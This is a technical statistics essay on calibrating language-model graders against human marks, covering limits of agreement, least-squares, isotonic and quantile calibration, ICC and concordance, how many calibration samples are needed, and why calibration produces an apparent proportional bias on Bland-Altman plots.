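In a large hypothetical exam, the human marks have a standard deviation of 3 and the AI's marks have a standard deviation of 4. The correlation is 0.8, and the AI's marks are 1.5 higher on average. The variance of the differences is 16 + 9 − 19.2 = 5.8. Of this, 2.56 comes from the mismatch of spread, and a linear rule cannot remove the other 3.24. The standard deviation of the differences is √5.8 = 2.41, so the limits of agreement are 1.5 ± 4.7, or −3.2 to +6.2.

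Bland and Altman suggested adjusting for a consistent bias by subtracting the mean difference. Taking 1.5 marks off every AI score brings the mean difference to zero but doesn't change the spread of the differences, so the limits become −4.7 to +4.7, no narrower than before. For the breathing meters, the same step would give limits of ±77.6 litres per minute, which is still far too wide.

**The least-squares line.** This line predicts the human score from the AI score, and its slope is r·s_H/s_A, which is 0.6 here. An AI score 5 marks above the AI average becomes a mark 3 above the human average. The standard deviation of the adjusted scores is 2.4, which is exactly r·s_H, so the mismatch disappears. The limits are then:

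±1.96 × s_H × √(1 − r²) = ±1.96 × 3 × 0.6 = ±3.5

No other linear rule gives narrower limits.

Corsi and colleagues tested a rule that matches the mean and spread of the AI scores to those of the human scores. Its slope is s_H/s_A, which is 0.75 in this exam. The variance of the differences becomes 2s_H²(1 − r) = 3.6, so the limits are ±3.7.

| Rule | Slope | Mean difference | SD of AI scores | SD of differences | r | Limits of agreement |
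|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 1 | +1.5 | 4.0 | 2.41 | 0.8 | −3.2 to +6.2 |
| Subtract mean difference | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.41 | 0.8 | ±4.7 |
| Least-squares line | 0.60 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.80 | 0.8 | ±3.5 |
| Match mean and spread | 0.75 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.8 | ±3.7 |

When the correlation is high, matching the spread of the AI's marks to the human's gives limits of agreement only slightly wider than those from least-squares calibration. They are wider by a factor of √(2/(1 + r)), or about 5% at r = 0.8. With matched spreads, the AI gives very high and very low marks about as often as the human does, while least-squares calibration moves its marks towards the average.

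Matching the AI's standard deviation to the human's can also widen the limits of agreement. If the AI's marks had a standard deviation of 2.4, they would already have the spread that gives the narrowest limits, and stretching them to 3 would widen the limits from ±3.5 to ±3.7. When r is 0.8, matching widens the limits whenever the AI's standard deviation is between 60% and 100% of the human's. A researcher who stretches an AI's bunched marks to make them look more human may therefore be making individual marks less accurate.

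**Isotonic regression and quantile mapping** can correct a curved relationship between AI and human scores, which a straight line cannot. The relationship is curved when, for example, the AI separates weak essays well but squeezes all the good ones into a few marks at the top.

Isotonic regression finds the rule with the smallest squared error among all rules whose output never falls as the AI score rises. For the six scripts, it starts from the average human mark at each AI score. That average is 8 where the AI gave 10, and 10 where it gave 11. It is 13 for the two scripts the AI gave 12, but drops to 12 for the one it gave 16. Because the output may not fall, the regression pools these three scripts and assigns each their average human mark, 12.67. The script the AI gave 17 gets 16.

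Quantile mapping matches the two sets of marks by rank, regardless of which script each mark belongs to, so the AI's second-highest mark, 16, becomes the human's second-highest, 14. It is a nonlinear version of matching the mean and spread, while isotonic regression is a nonlinear version of least squares. Subasic and colleagues tried both methods on separate data. Both reduced the average error, but isotonic regression typically left the overall distribution of scores less like the human one than it was before calibration.

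Isotonic regression and quantile mapping can both raise r as well as narrow the limits. Some of the improvement may be real, because straightening a curved relationship makes it fit a line better, but some may come from fitting quirks of the calibration set. On the six scripts, isotonic regression raises r from 0.75 to 0.97 and gives limits of ±1.4, compared with ±3.7 for the least-squares line. Quantile mapping gives an r of 0.90 and limits of ±2.5. The isotonic and quantile figures are unreliable because both rules have nearly as many steps as there are scripts.

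### What correlation does a tolerance require?

The least-squares formula can be turned around to find the lowest r at which a linear rule could meet a given tolerance, T:

r = √[1 − (T ÷ 1.96s_H)²]

Suppose the exam board will accept differences of up to T = 1.5 marks. With s_H = 3, T ÷ (1.96s_H) is 0.255, so r has to be at least 0.97. The AI in the example has an r of 0.8, so a researcher can rule out every linear adjustment without trying any.

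A useful baseline for the AI is a grader that gives every script the average human mark without reading it. Its mean difference is zero and its limits of agreement are ±1.96s_H, or ±5.9 marks in this exam.

| r | Limits after least squares, when s_H = 3 | Width compared with giving everyone the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | ±5.1 | 87% |
| 0.70 | ±4.2 | 71% |
| 0.80 | ±3.5 | 60% |
| 0.90 | ±2.6 | 44% |
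| 0.95 | ±1.8 | 31% |
| 0.97 | ±1.4 | 24% |

Many of the correlations that Li and colleagues collected were between 0.50 and 0.80. At those levels, even the best linear rule leaves limits of agreement at least 60% as wide as those from giving every essay the same mark. Matching the mean and spread produces wider limits than the best linear rule, and if r is below 0.5, they are also wider than those from a single mark for every essay.

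The values of r and s_H have to come from the same kind of sample. A researcher who takes r from a study with an unusually wide range of work and s_H from an ordinary class will predict limits that are too narrow.

### Why the mean difference is zero on the calibration set

All of these rules bring the mean difference on the calibration set to zero, or very close to it. The least-squares line and the matching rule both map the mean AI score to the mean human mark. Isotonic regression gives each pooled group its average human mark, so the differences within each group cancel out. Quantile mapping can leave a small mean difference when many scripts share the same score.

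When a paper reports "no bias after calibration" on the calibration set, the arithmetic therefore guarantees that result. The mean difference on the test set is an empirical estimate of the remaining bias, and it will rarely be exactly zero. In the example, with 50 scripts for calibration and 50 for testing, its standard error after simple subtraction is 2.41 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.48 marks, so a difference of nearly a mark in either direction could be due to chance.

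The limits for new work are also wider than the formulas suggest, because the researcher has to estimate the rule from a limited number of scripts. Bland (2004), in *How do I compare methods of measurement*, explains how to allow for this when predicting one measurement from another. For a new script with AI score A, the standard error of the predicted human score is:

standard error = s_res × √[1 + 1/n + (A − mean A)² ÷ SS_A]

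n is the number of calibration scripts, s_res is the standard deviation of the human scores around the line, and SS_A is the sum of the squared distances of the calibration set's AI scores from their mean. The 1 under the root represents the scatter of individual scripts, which would remain even if we knew the line perfectly. The 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term accounts for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows as the AI score moves away from that mean.

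Bland used 12 people's results on two lung tests with different units. One measures the fastest rate at which a person can breathe out, and the other measures the volume breathed out in one second. For someone with an average result on the first test, the line predicts the second to within about 1.4 litres. The same formula gives 1.6 litres for the person with the lowest result. Bland treats this prediction interval as closely related to the limits of agreement and says it can be judged against the same tolerance.

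With 20 calibration scripts from the exam, the formula widens the least-squares limits from ±3.5 to about ±3.6 for an average script and ±4.0 for one that the AI scored two standard deviations above its average. With 200 scripts, the limits for both are within a tenth of a mark of ±3.5, so the widening no longer matters.

Flexible rules are affected more because they have more to estimate. We can check this on the six scripts by leaving out each one in turn, fitting the rule to the other five, and applying it to the one left out. The table shows the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. For isotonic regression, a score between two fitted points gets a value between theirs, and a score beyond the ends gets the nearest fitted value.

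| Rule | Error on the scripts used to fit it | Error on the script left out |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Subtract mean difference | 1.83 | 2.19 |
| Least-squares line | 1.71 | 2.59 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.67 | 2.30 |

Every calibration rule appears to improve the marks on the scripts used to fit it but makes them worse on the script left out. Six scripts are far too few for calibration, but the same problem occurs to a lesser degree in larger samples. With only a few dozen human-scored scripts, subtracting the mean difference may be safer than a more complex correction.

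### Concordance and intraclass correlation

Some statistics try to combine correlation and agreement in a single number. Lin's concordance correlation coefficient, introduced in 1989, is r multiplied by a penalty for differences in mean and spread. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square*, give a formula that, in the notation used here, becomes:

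concordance = 2r·s_A·s_H ÷ (s_A² + s_H² + d²)

The coefficient equals 1 only if every pair of scores is identical. When r is positive, it cannot be higher than r, and it equals r when the two graders have the same mean and spread.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) starts from a different idea. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe each score as the sum of an overall average, the script's own level, the grader's bias and random noise. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between scripts. It has two main forms for single scores:

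absolute agreement, ICC(A,1) = script variance ÷ (script variance + bias variance + noise variance)

consistency, ICC(C,1) = script variance ÷ (script variance + noise variance)

The consistency form leaves out the bias, so a grader that is always exactly 10 marks too generous can still score a perfect 1. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) gives this form for two graders as 2r·s_A·s_H ÷ (s_A² + s_H²). This is Lin's formula without d², and it still falls if the graders' spreads differ. In large samples, the absolute-agreement form and quadratic weighted kappa are both almost the same as Lin's coefficient. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Li and colleagues preferred it and found it used most often in research on essay scoring.

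These are the values for the exam example:

| Rule | r | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC or concordance | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.70 | −3.2 to +6.2 |
| Subtract mean difference | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | ±4.7 |
| Least-squares line | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | ±3.5 |
| Match mean and spread | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | ±3.7 |

Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC when there is bias, since a consistency value well above the absolute-agreement value suggests bias. In the raw scores, consistency is 0.77 and absolute agreement is 0.70. Subtracting the mean difference closes this gap. On the calibration set, the gap closes automatically, for the same reason that the mean difference there is zero.

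The last two rows disagree about which rule is better. Least squares gives the narrower limits, but matching the spread gives the higher concordance. Pandit and Schuller proved that this can happen in general: a lower mean squared error does not guarantee a higher concordance. They showed that:

concordance = 1 ÷ (1 + mean squared error ÷ 2C)

C is the covariance, r·s_A·s_H, which measures how strongly the two sets of scores vary together. Pulling the AI's scores towards the average reduces the mean squared error from 3.60 to 3.24, but it reduces the covariance by a larger proportion, from 7.20 to 5.76, so the concordance falls. The bounds on concordance are wide. With human scores as spread out as these and a mean squared error of 3.6, it could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.89. A study that chooses its calibration rule by concordance may therefore choose a different rule from one that uses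 the width of the limits of agreement. If the purpose is to keep each student's mark close to the human one, the limits are the better guide, because they are in marks.

The choice of coefficient often makes little difference. De Raadt and colleagues found that r, the consistency ICC and two rank correlations led to the same conclusion in virtually all of their comparisons, and that r, the ICC and quadratic kappa are close when the graders have similar means and spreads. Raw AI scores often have a different mean or spread from human scores, so naming the coefficient matters most when reporting results for them.

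*Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compared a language model's ratings of medical communication skills with the average of several human ratings. The correlation was 0.759 and the ICC(A,1) was 0.746. Because the two are so close, the model's ratings must have had nearly the same mean and spread as the human averages. A linear adjustment could raise the ICC by only about 0.01, so any large improvement would have to come from better grading.

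Like r, the ICC and concordance have the weakness of rising when the sample contains a wider range of work. Script variance is in the numerator of both ICC formulas, so adding some very weak and very strong essays increases the ICC even if the graders disagree by as many marks as before. Neither form of the ICC can show whether the differences are within a tolerance of 3 marks.

Whether consistency is enough depends on what the scores are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this distinction with ratings of photographs. A researcher who wants the highest- and lowest-rated faces can ignore one rater being more generous than another, but a researcher who wants every face above a fixed score cannot. Similarly, consistency is enough for awarding a prize to the ten best essays, but not for applying a pass mark.

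*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates language models only by their rank correlation with expert reviewers. It gives two reasons for this choice. Funders use panel scores to rank applications, and anyone who needs scores on the human scale can rescale them afterwards. The first reason is sound for a funder that works down a ranked list until the money runs out. The second is weaker, because rescaling corrects the average and the spread but leaves the s_H²(1 − r²) part of the disagreement unchanged. If an applicant had to reach a fixed score to be funded, a rank correlation would not show how far the rescaled AI score was likely to be from the experts' score.

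## How far has calibration narrowed the limits in practice?

A least-squares line can narrow the limits of agreement only as far as the correlation allows. Kim and colleagues measured how close a real AI grader comes to this bound, using test work not used to fit the line. Calibration made the limits about a quarter narrower, but they were still more than twice as wide as the researchers' illustrative tolerance.

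### 930 answers from three courses

The answers came from three courses at one institution: 421 from Photoshop Design, 405 from Prompt Engineering and 104 from AI Video Production. All were written answers, so the AI saw no images or videos, even in the design courses. Two instructors and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, scored each answer from 0 to 3 on accuracy, logical flow, specificity, quality and originality, for a total out of 15. The human reference is the average of the two instructors' totals.

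Kim and colleagues tested each course's line on the 30% of answers held back from fitting it, about 279 in all, along with a simpler rule that corrects only the bias:

| Scores | Mean difference | Limits of agreement | Mean absolute error | r | ICC (consistency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −0.05 | −4.29 to +4.19 | 1.62 | 0.799 | 0.774 |
| Bias corrected | +0.08 | −4.04 to +4.19 | 1.59 | 0.803 | 0.782 |
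| Linear rule for each course | +0.09 | −3.16 to +3.33 | 1.22 | 0.806 | 0.782 |

Correcting the AI's bias in each of the three courses narrowed the limits of agreement by only 3%, because a bias of about half a mark is small compared with the scatter of individual answers. Across all 930 answers, the AI was too generous by 0.44 marks in Prompt Engineering and too harsh by 0.50 in Photoshop Design and 0.59 in AI Video Production. Weighted by the number of answers, these biases nearly cancel, so the pooled mean difference of −0.10 hides them. The correction still matters for fairness between courses.

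The linear rule did much more, reducing the standard deviation of the differences from 2.16 marks to 1.65, which narrowed the limits by 24%. It also cut the mean absolute error by 25%. With about 279 test answers, the 95% confidence interval for the calibrated upper limit runs from roughly 3.0 to 3.7 marks, so the limit is estimated fairly precisely.

Kim and colleagues use 1.5 marks as an example of a difference an institution might accept. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 51% of the raw scores were within 1.5 marks of the human reference, and calibration raised this to about 63%. A linear rule would need a correlation of about 0.96 to bring 95% of scores within that range, but this grader's correlation was 0.80.

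They also checked how often the AI and the human reference put an answer on the same side of two illustrative thresholds:

| Threshold | Answers | Agreement, raw | Agreement, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 marks | All | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| 9 marks | Human reference within 1.5 marks of threshold | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 12 marks | All | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| 12 marks | Human reference within 1.5 marks of threshold | 60.8% | 68.8% |

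At the 12-mark threshold, the AI and the instructors disagreed on nearly one answer in three before calibration and nearly one in four after it.

Kim and colleagues used a single random split, and another split would have given somewhat different figures. They also kept at least four non-submissions in the data as zeros, which count as perfect agreement even though nobody graded anything. In 74 cases the AI's total did not equal the sum of its own five scores, but recalculating the totals changed the overall ICC only from 0.763 to 0.760.

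### Why the limits narrowed but the ICC barely rose

The limits of agreement narrowed by a quarter, but the ICC rose by less than 0.01 because of how widely the AI's scores were spread. Kim and colleagues do not report the figures in this part, which are reconstructed from the published results.

The width of the limits divided by 3.92 gives the standard deviation of the differences. The ratio of the two graders' spreads comes from dividing the consistency ICC by r. If q is the AI's standard deviation divided by the human one, then:

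ICC ÷ r = 2q ÷ (1 + q²)

For the raw scores this is 0.774 ÷ 0.799 = 0.969, which means that q is either 1.29 or its reciprocal, 0.78. Kim and colleagues found that the AI tended to be harsher on weak answers and more generous on strong ones, so its scores must have been the more spread out, and q is 1.29. The variance identity from the previous section then gives the two standard deviations, and splits the variance of the differences into a part that a linear rule can remove and a part that it cannot:

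| Scores | SD of AI scores | SD of human scores | Removable variance | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.59 | 2.79 | 1.87 | 2.81 |
| Bias corrected | 3.52 | 2.79 | 1.63 | 2.77 |
| Linear rule for each course | 2.18 | 2.79 | less than 0.01 | 2.73 |

The human scores were the same throughout, so their standard deviation should be the same in every row. It comes out at 2.79 each time, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

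The linear rule removed nearly all the variance that any linear rule could, by shrinking the AI's spread from 29% wider than the instructors' to 22% narrower. The formula above gives the same result for a ratio and its reciprocal, and 1.29 is almost exactly the reciprocal of 0.78. The mismatch in spread therefore lowered the ICC about as much after calibration, when the AI's scores were too bunched, as it had before, when they were too spread out.

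If Kim and colleagues had instead matched the spread of the AI's marks to that of the instructors' marks, the ICC would have risen to about 0.81. The limits of agreement would have been about ±3.4 marks rather than ±3.2, and neither is close to ±1.5.

The small increase in r, only 0.007, comes from using a separate line for each course.

### Zero offset and a narrower range

The same bunching appears in a much larger medical evaluation, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten language models' diagnoses for patients at a public hospital in South Africa. The comparison needed more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for doctors, so a jury of three of those models scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5. Panels of specialists scored 330 of the diagnoses, and the jury was about one point stricter.

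Bassett and colleagues corrected this with isotonic regression, fitting a separate rule for each juror on each of four criteria. They tested the rules by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and predicts each part with a rule fitted to the other four. But for the final scores, they fitted the rules to all 330 human scores. They correctly state that the resulting mean offset of zero is "by construction".

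*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models' scores with workers' ratings and calibrates the scores using isotonic regression with five folds. Each human-rated item gets its correction from a rule fitted to the other folds, and all the ratings of one task stay in the same fold. Calibration still removed the error in the average level, and this is a real finding because fitting and testing were separate.

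Calibration also compressed the medical scores, reducing the variation between the best and worst performers from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the ceiling of the scale, since the rule raises every score but none can exceed 5. Two other effects probably contributed. The same gap is a smaller percentage of a higher score, and least-squares rules pull scores towards the average whenever the correlation is imperfect. The jury's rank correlations with the specialists ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, low enough for considerable shrinkage. GPT-5.1 came first both before and after calibration, but the size of its lead differed between the two sets of scores.

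Subasic and colleagues give the clearest evidence that error can fall substantially without any improvement in ranking. Their preferred method, streaming quantile matching, is a form of quantile mapping that updates after each new human score. It reduced the median error on a five-point scale by 31%, to 0.53 points. Calibration also brought weaker graders closer to stronger ones. Averaged over all the methods, it cut the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, and the much larger GPT-5 from about 0.14 points to 0.02. This suggests that most of the small model's disadvantage came from how it used the scale. The gap widened for one of the smallest models, Qwen3.5-2b, although up to 20% of that model's outputs could not be processed properly.

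### How many human-scored examples does calibration need?

A simple calibration rule stops improving surprisingly early as training examples are added. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, fitted a straight line and a neural network that could follow a curve, first to 100 examples and then to 1,500, and tested both on 200 others.

| Rule | Examples | Mean absolute error | r |
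|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | – | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 |

The extra 1,400 examples barely changed the straight line's error. Morandi repeated the comparison with 50 random splits and found average errors of 0.387 and 0.384. A line has only an intercept and a slope, and 100 examples were enough to estimate both. The neural network kept improving because the relationship was curved, though its results come from a single run.

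The reference scores in this experiment came from GPT-4, not humans, and Morandi generated the "judge" scores from them with a formula that included a curve, random noise and a bias of about −0.7 points. The experiment shows how the two rules behave when the correlation is about 0.9 and the curve is known to exist, but it does not establish that real graders have such a curve.

Subasic and colleagues reached a similar figure with real human ratings. Stopping after 200 examples gave about the same error as using all of them, and stopping after 100 raised it by about 2%. For methods fitted in one go, using the whole calibration set instead of a tenth of it reduced the error by only 4.3%. Judging from the dataset sizes, a tenth was roughly 60 to 170 examples.

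The kind of task mattered more than the amount of data. On BiGGen Bench, a dataset with a different rubric for each item, every method had larger errors than it did elsewhere. Subasic and colleagues recommend a separate rule for each task or rubric, as Kim and colleagues used for each course. The relevant sample size is then the number of examples per rule. The AI Video Production course had only about 73 answers for fitting its line, although the study had 930 in total.

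Small calibration sets can do harm when the AI barely agrees with humans to begin with. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied answers to health questions in three Indian languages, which people and language models had scored on four criteria. They took two fine-tuned models, fitted a line for each criterion, and calculated r on the remaining answers with all four criteria pooled:

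| Human-scored items used | r, first model | r, second model |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

With fewer than about 40 items, the 95% interval for r included zero. A linear rule can change r here because each of the four criteria has its own line, and because a line fitted to so few items may slope the wrong way. With a true correlation of 0.14 and 20 items, the fitted slope is negative about a quarter of the time, which reverses the order of the answers.

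Forty is therefore not a general minimum. The number depends on r, as the formula for the uncertainty of a fitted slope shows:

standard error of slope ÷ slope = √[(1/r² − 1) ÷ (n − 2)]

where n is the number of calibration scripts. This gives:

| r | 20 scripts | 40 scripts | 100 scripts | 200 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 155% | 107% | 67% | 47% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 18% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
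| 0.90 | 11% | 8% | 5% | 3% |

At r = 0.8, 40 scripts give a usable slope and 100 give a good one. At r = 0.15, the slope is still very uncertain with 200 scripts. Even a precise slope would help little, because the best line would narrow the limits by only about 1% compared with giving every script the average mark.

Correcting the bias alone can take fewer examples, depending on how large the bias is. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human scores on three large essay datasets. For each combination of model, prompt and criterion, the sample grew by five essays at a time until a 95% confidence interval for the mean difference excluded zero. The median sample needed was 5 essays on two datasets and 10 on the third. But on two of the datasets, one combination in ten needed about 176 essays or more,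 and the highest number was 1,460.

That highest figure came from a model whose bias was only about −0.05 points on a six-point scale, too small to be worth correcting. The low figures need more caution, because this kind of interval always excludes zero when five differences all have the same sign, which would happen about once in 16 attempts even with no bias. Detecting a bias is also easier than measuring it precisely. With the spread that remained after calibration in the three-course study, 40 scripts would estimate the mean difference to within about 0.5 marks, and 100 scripts to within about 0.3.

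Human scores used to fit a rule are not available for testing it. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats calibration and validation as competing uses of the same limited stock of human labels. For a linear rule at a correlation of around 0.8, the scores are usually more useful for testing. Fitting the line to 100 scripts instead of an unlimited number widens the limits by about 1%, while testing on 100 scripts leaves each limit uncertain by about a third of a standard deviation. A researcher with 200 human-scored scripts could reasonably use half for fitting and half for testing, or use cross-validation so that every script serves both purposes.

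### Changing the prompt instead

A new prompt can raise r because the AI grades the work again and may rank it differently. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a related version of their first model reached an r of 0.184 when its prompt included three human-scored examples, which was higher than rescaling achieved with 160 examples.

*Calibrating Generative AI for Second Language Writing Assessment* (Farzi, 2024) reports a much larger increase. At the University of Ottawa, Farzi had ChatGPT 3.5 score 60 essays by 30 learners of English and compared its totals with the course professor's. The rubric kept the same four categories, each marked out of five, but Farzi changed the prompt twice. In the second version, Farzi told the model not to penalise minor errors heavily and to give equal weight to organisation and argument. The third version added examples of strong, middling and weak work.

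| Prompt | r | Mean difference | t statistic | SD of differences (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.76 | −2.45 | 5.21 | 3.6 |
| Clearer guidance | 0.85 | −1.70 | 3.18 | 4.1 |
| Guidance and examples | 0.94 | −0.95 | 1.02 | 7.2 |

At least one of the published figures is probably wrong. The first two columns of results suggest that the prompt improved both the ranking and the bias, but the last column gives reason to doubt this. The t statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error, so with 60 essays we can use it to calculate the standard deviation of the differences, which apparently doubled. That would put the final limits of agreement at about −15 to +13 marks on a 20-mark scale, and differences that large are almost impossible to reconcile with an r of 0.94.

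Farzi also emphasises that the final mean difference was no longer statistically significant. If the standard deviation had stayed at 3.6, a difference of −0.95 would have been barely significant, with a t statistic of about 2.0. The study had only one human rater and measured every prompt on the same 60 essays, with no separate test set, so it illustrates how a prompt could raise r but is weak evidence of how much.

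A more detailed prompt can also make agreement worse. In a more recent study, Kucia and colleagues compared a short prompt that only named the criteria with a long one that included the full rubric. For Llama 3.1 70B, the long prompt raised quadratic weighted kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 on essays with a single overall score, but lowered the average kappa from 0.32 to 0.24 on essays with six separate scores.

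Despite the drop, the model may have been just as good at telling strong essays from weak ones. For cohesion, one of the six criteria, kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.41 while the mean difference went from −0.12 to −0.55 points. Kappa nearly equals the concordance coefficient in large samples, so combining it with the published means and spreads gives an estimate of r, about 0.59 for both prompts. The estimated limits of agreement are also equally wide for both, at about ±1.1 points around the mean difference. The longer prompt had mainly made the model harsher, and subtracting the new mean difference would reverse most of the drop in kappa.

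## Why can a well-calibrated grader still show a slope on the plot?

A least-squares rule leaves the AI's marks less spread out than the human's. On the Bland-Altman plot, the differences (AI minus human) therefore tend to be positive for weak work and negative for strong work, which makes the AI look too generous at the bottom of the scale and too harsh at the top. This is proportional bias, a difference that rises or falls steadily with the level of the score. After calibration, it can appear even when the rule is exactly right, although statisticians usually take it as a sign that something is wrong with one of the methods.

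The six invented scripts are an example. These are their marks after adjustment with the line 2.25 + 0.75 × AI score:

| Script | Human | Calibrated AI | Average | Difference (AI − human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9.75 | 8.88 | +1.75 |
| B | 10 | 10.50 | 10.25 | +0.50 |
| C | 12 | 14.25 | 13.13 | +2.25 |
| D | 12 | 11.25 | 11.63 | −0.75 |
| E | 14 | 11.25 | 12.63 | −2.75 |
| F | 16 | 15.00 | 15.50 | −1.00 |

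After calibration, the differences are positive for the human's two lowest marks and negative for the two highest. The correlation between the difference and the average is −0.40. It was exactly zero for the raw marks, so the calibration created the slope.

Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, produced the same effect on a larger scale. He simulated a manufacturer who takes raw readings from 400 people with a new instrument, fits a regression line that predicts an established measurement (the criterion) from those readings, and builds that line into the instrument. A researcher then compares the instrument with the criterion on 400 new people.

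When Hopkins regressed the criterion on the instrument's readings for the new people, the slope was close to 1 and the intercept close to 0, as they should be. But the Bland-Altman plot for the same people showed a clear trend. (Hopkins subtracted the instrument from the criterion, so his trend rises. It falls if the subtraction is reversed to match AI minus human.) Someone relying on the plot would conclude that the manufacturer had calibrated the instrument badly, or that the new people differed from the original ones. Hopkins knew both conclusions were false because he had built the simulation.

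### Where the slope comes from

Suppose a calibrated AI gives 14 marks to a batch of scripts. If the rule is right, the human marks for those scripts average 14, but half might be 12 and half 16. The scripts the human marked 12 have a difference (AI minus human) of +2 and an average of 13, while those marked 16 have a difference of −2 and an average of 15. The dots for these scripts therefore slope down from left to right. The same happens at every other AI mark, which produces a downward trend across the whole plot. Hopkins adds that a wide range of readings spreads the trend out, so it is fainter when the random error is small compared with the real variation between people.

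The size of the trend follows from a formula in a later paper by the inventors of the plot, Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*. In the notation used here, it is:

correlation of difference with average = (s_A² − s_H²) ÷ √[(s_A² + s_H²)² − 4r²·s_A²·s_H²]

The top line is zero when the two graders' marks are equally spread, which is why the raw marks for the six scripts gave a flat plot. Least-squares calibration makes the AI's standard deviation, s_A, equal to r·s_H. Putting this into the formula gives:

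- The top becomes −s_H²(1 − r²).
- The expression under the root becomes s_H⁴ × [(1 + r²)² − 4r⁴], which factorises into s_H⁴ × (1 − r²)(1 + 3r²).
- The s_H² cancels, and so does one factor of √(1 − r²).

The result depends only on r:

correlation of difference with average = −√[(1 − r²) ÷ (1 + 3r²)]

Bland and Altman give similar formulas for plotting the difference against one of the two measurements. When the AI scores have the calibrated spread, the difference has a correlation of −√(1 − r²) with the human score and zero with the calibrated AI score.

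| r | Difference against average | Difference against human score | Difference against calibrated AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.24 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.35 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.55 | −0.80 | 0 |

Hopkins's simulation fits this formula. In *Bland and Altman agreement method*, Cesana and Antonelli (2023) used his settings to calculate a correlation of 0.867 between the criterion and the calibrated instrument, and an expected correlation of −0.28 between the difference and the average. In the three-course study, the raw AI marks were more spread out than the instructors'. The reconstructed standard deviations imply that calibration turned an upward trend of about +0.39 into a downward one of about −0.39.

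Unequal random error can also cause a misleading slope. Hopkins also simulated two unbiased measurements of a quantity with a standard deviation of 5, one with random errors of standard deviation 1 and the other with errors of standard deviation 2. The noisier measurement is slightly more spread out, so its Bland-Altman plot against the other has a weak upward trend, with an expected correlation of only 0.13. Bland and Altman had already acknowledged this effect and expected it to be noticeable only when one method has considerably more error than the other. The slope caused by calibration is easier to detect. With r = 0.8 and 100 test scripts, a standard significance test would detect "proportional bias" about 95% of the time, even with a perfectly calibrated grader.

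### Which score belongs on the horizontal axis?

Bland and Altman wrote the 1995 paper to answer researchers who wanted to plot the difference against a "gold standard" measurement instead of the average. They used 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one from the finger and one from the arm, the standard method. The difference, finger minus arm, had a correlation of +0.17 with the average, −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading. The same differences therefore appeared to rise or fall with blood pressure, depending on which measurement was on the horizontal axis.

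The slope appears because an error in the arm reading affects both the reading and the difference. An arm reading that is too high moves the dot to the right and makes finger minus arm too low. For two equally spread methods with no real trend, the correlation between the difference and the standard method is −√[(1 − r)/2], or −0.29 for the blood pressure data, while the correlation between the difference and the average is zero. This is a good reason to use the average when comparing two raw measurements with about the same spread, but after least-squares calibration the spreads are no longer similar.

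Krouwer (2008), in *Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2*, argued instead for plotting the differences against X when X is a reference method. MedCalc offers this as an alternative to plotting against the average. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used*, give a strong example in favour of using the reference. They simulated a nearly error-free reference and a new method that squeezed the true values to 75% of their range and added a lot of noise. The new method's bias ran from +0.75 at the bottom of the range to −5.5 at the top, but the plot against the average was flat because the noise widened the new method's spread by about as much as the squeezing narrowed it. Regression on the reference gave a slope of 0.79, close to the true 0.75.

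A flat plot against the average therefore doesn't prove that an AI grader treats weak and strong work alike. But Taffé and colleagues recommend using the reference as the axis only when it is almost free of error. They suggest that the variance of the true values should be at least 100 times the variance of the reference's errors. Two human graders that precise would correlate at about 0.99, far above the 0.47 to 0.93 reported for psychology markers. If the axis is an ordinary human mark, much of the slope may come from errors in that mark.

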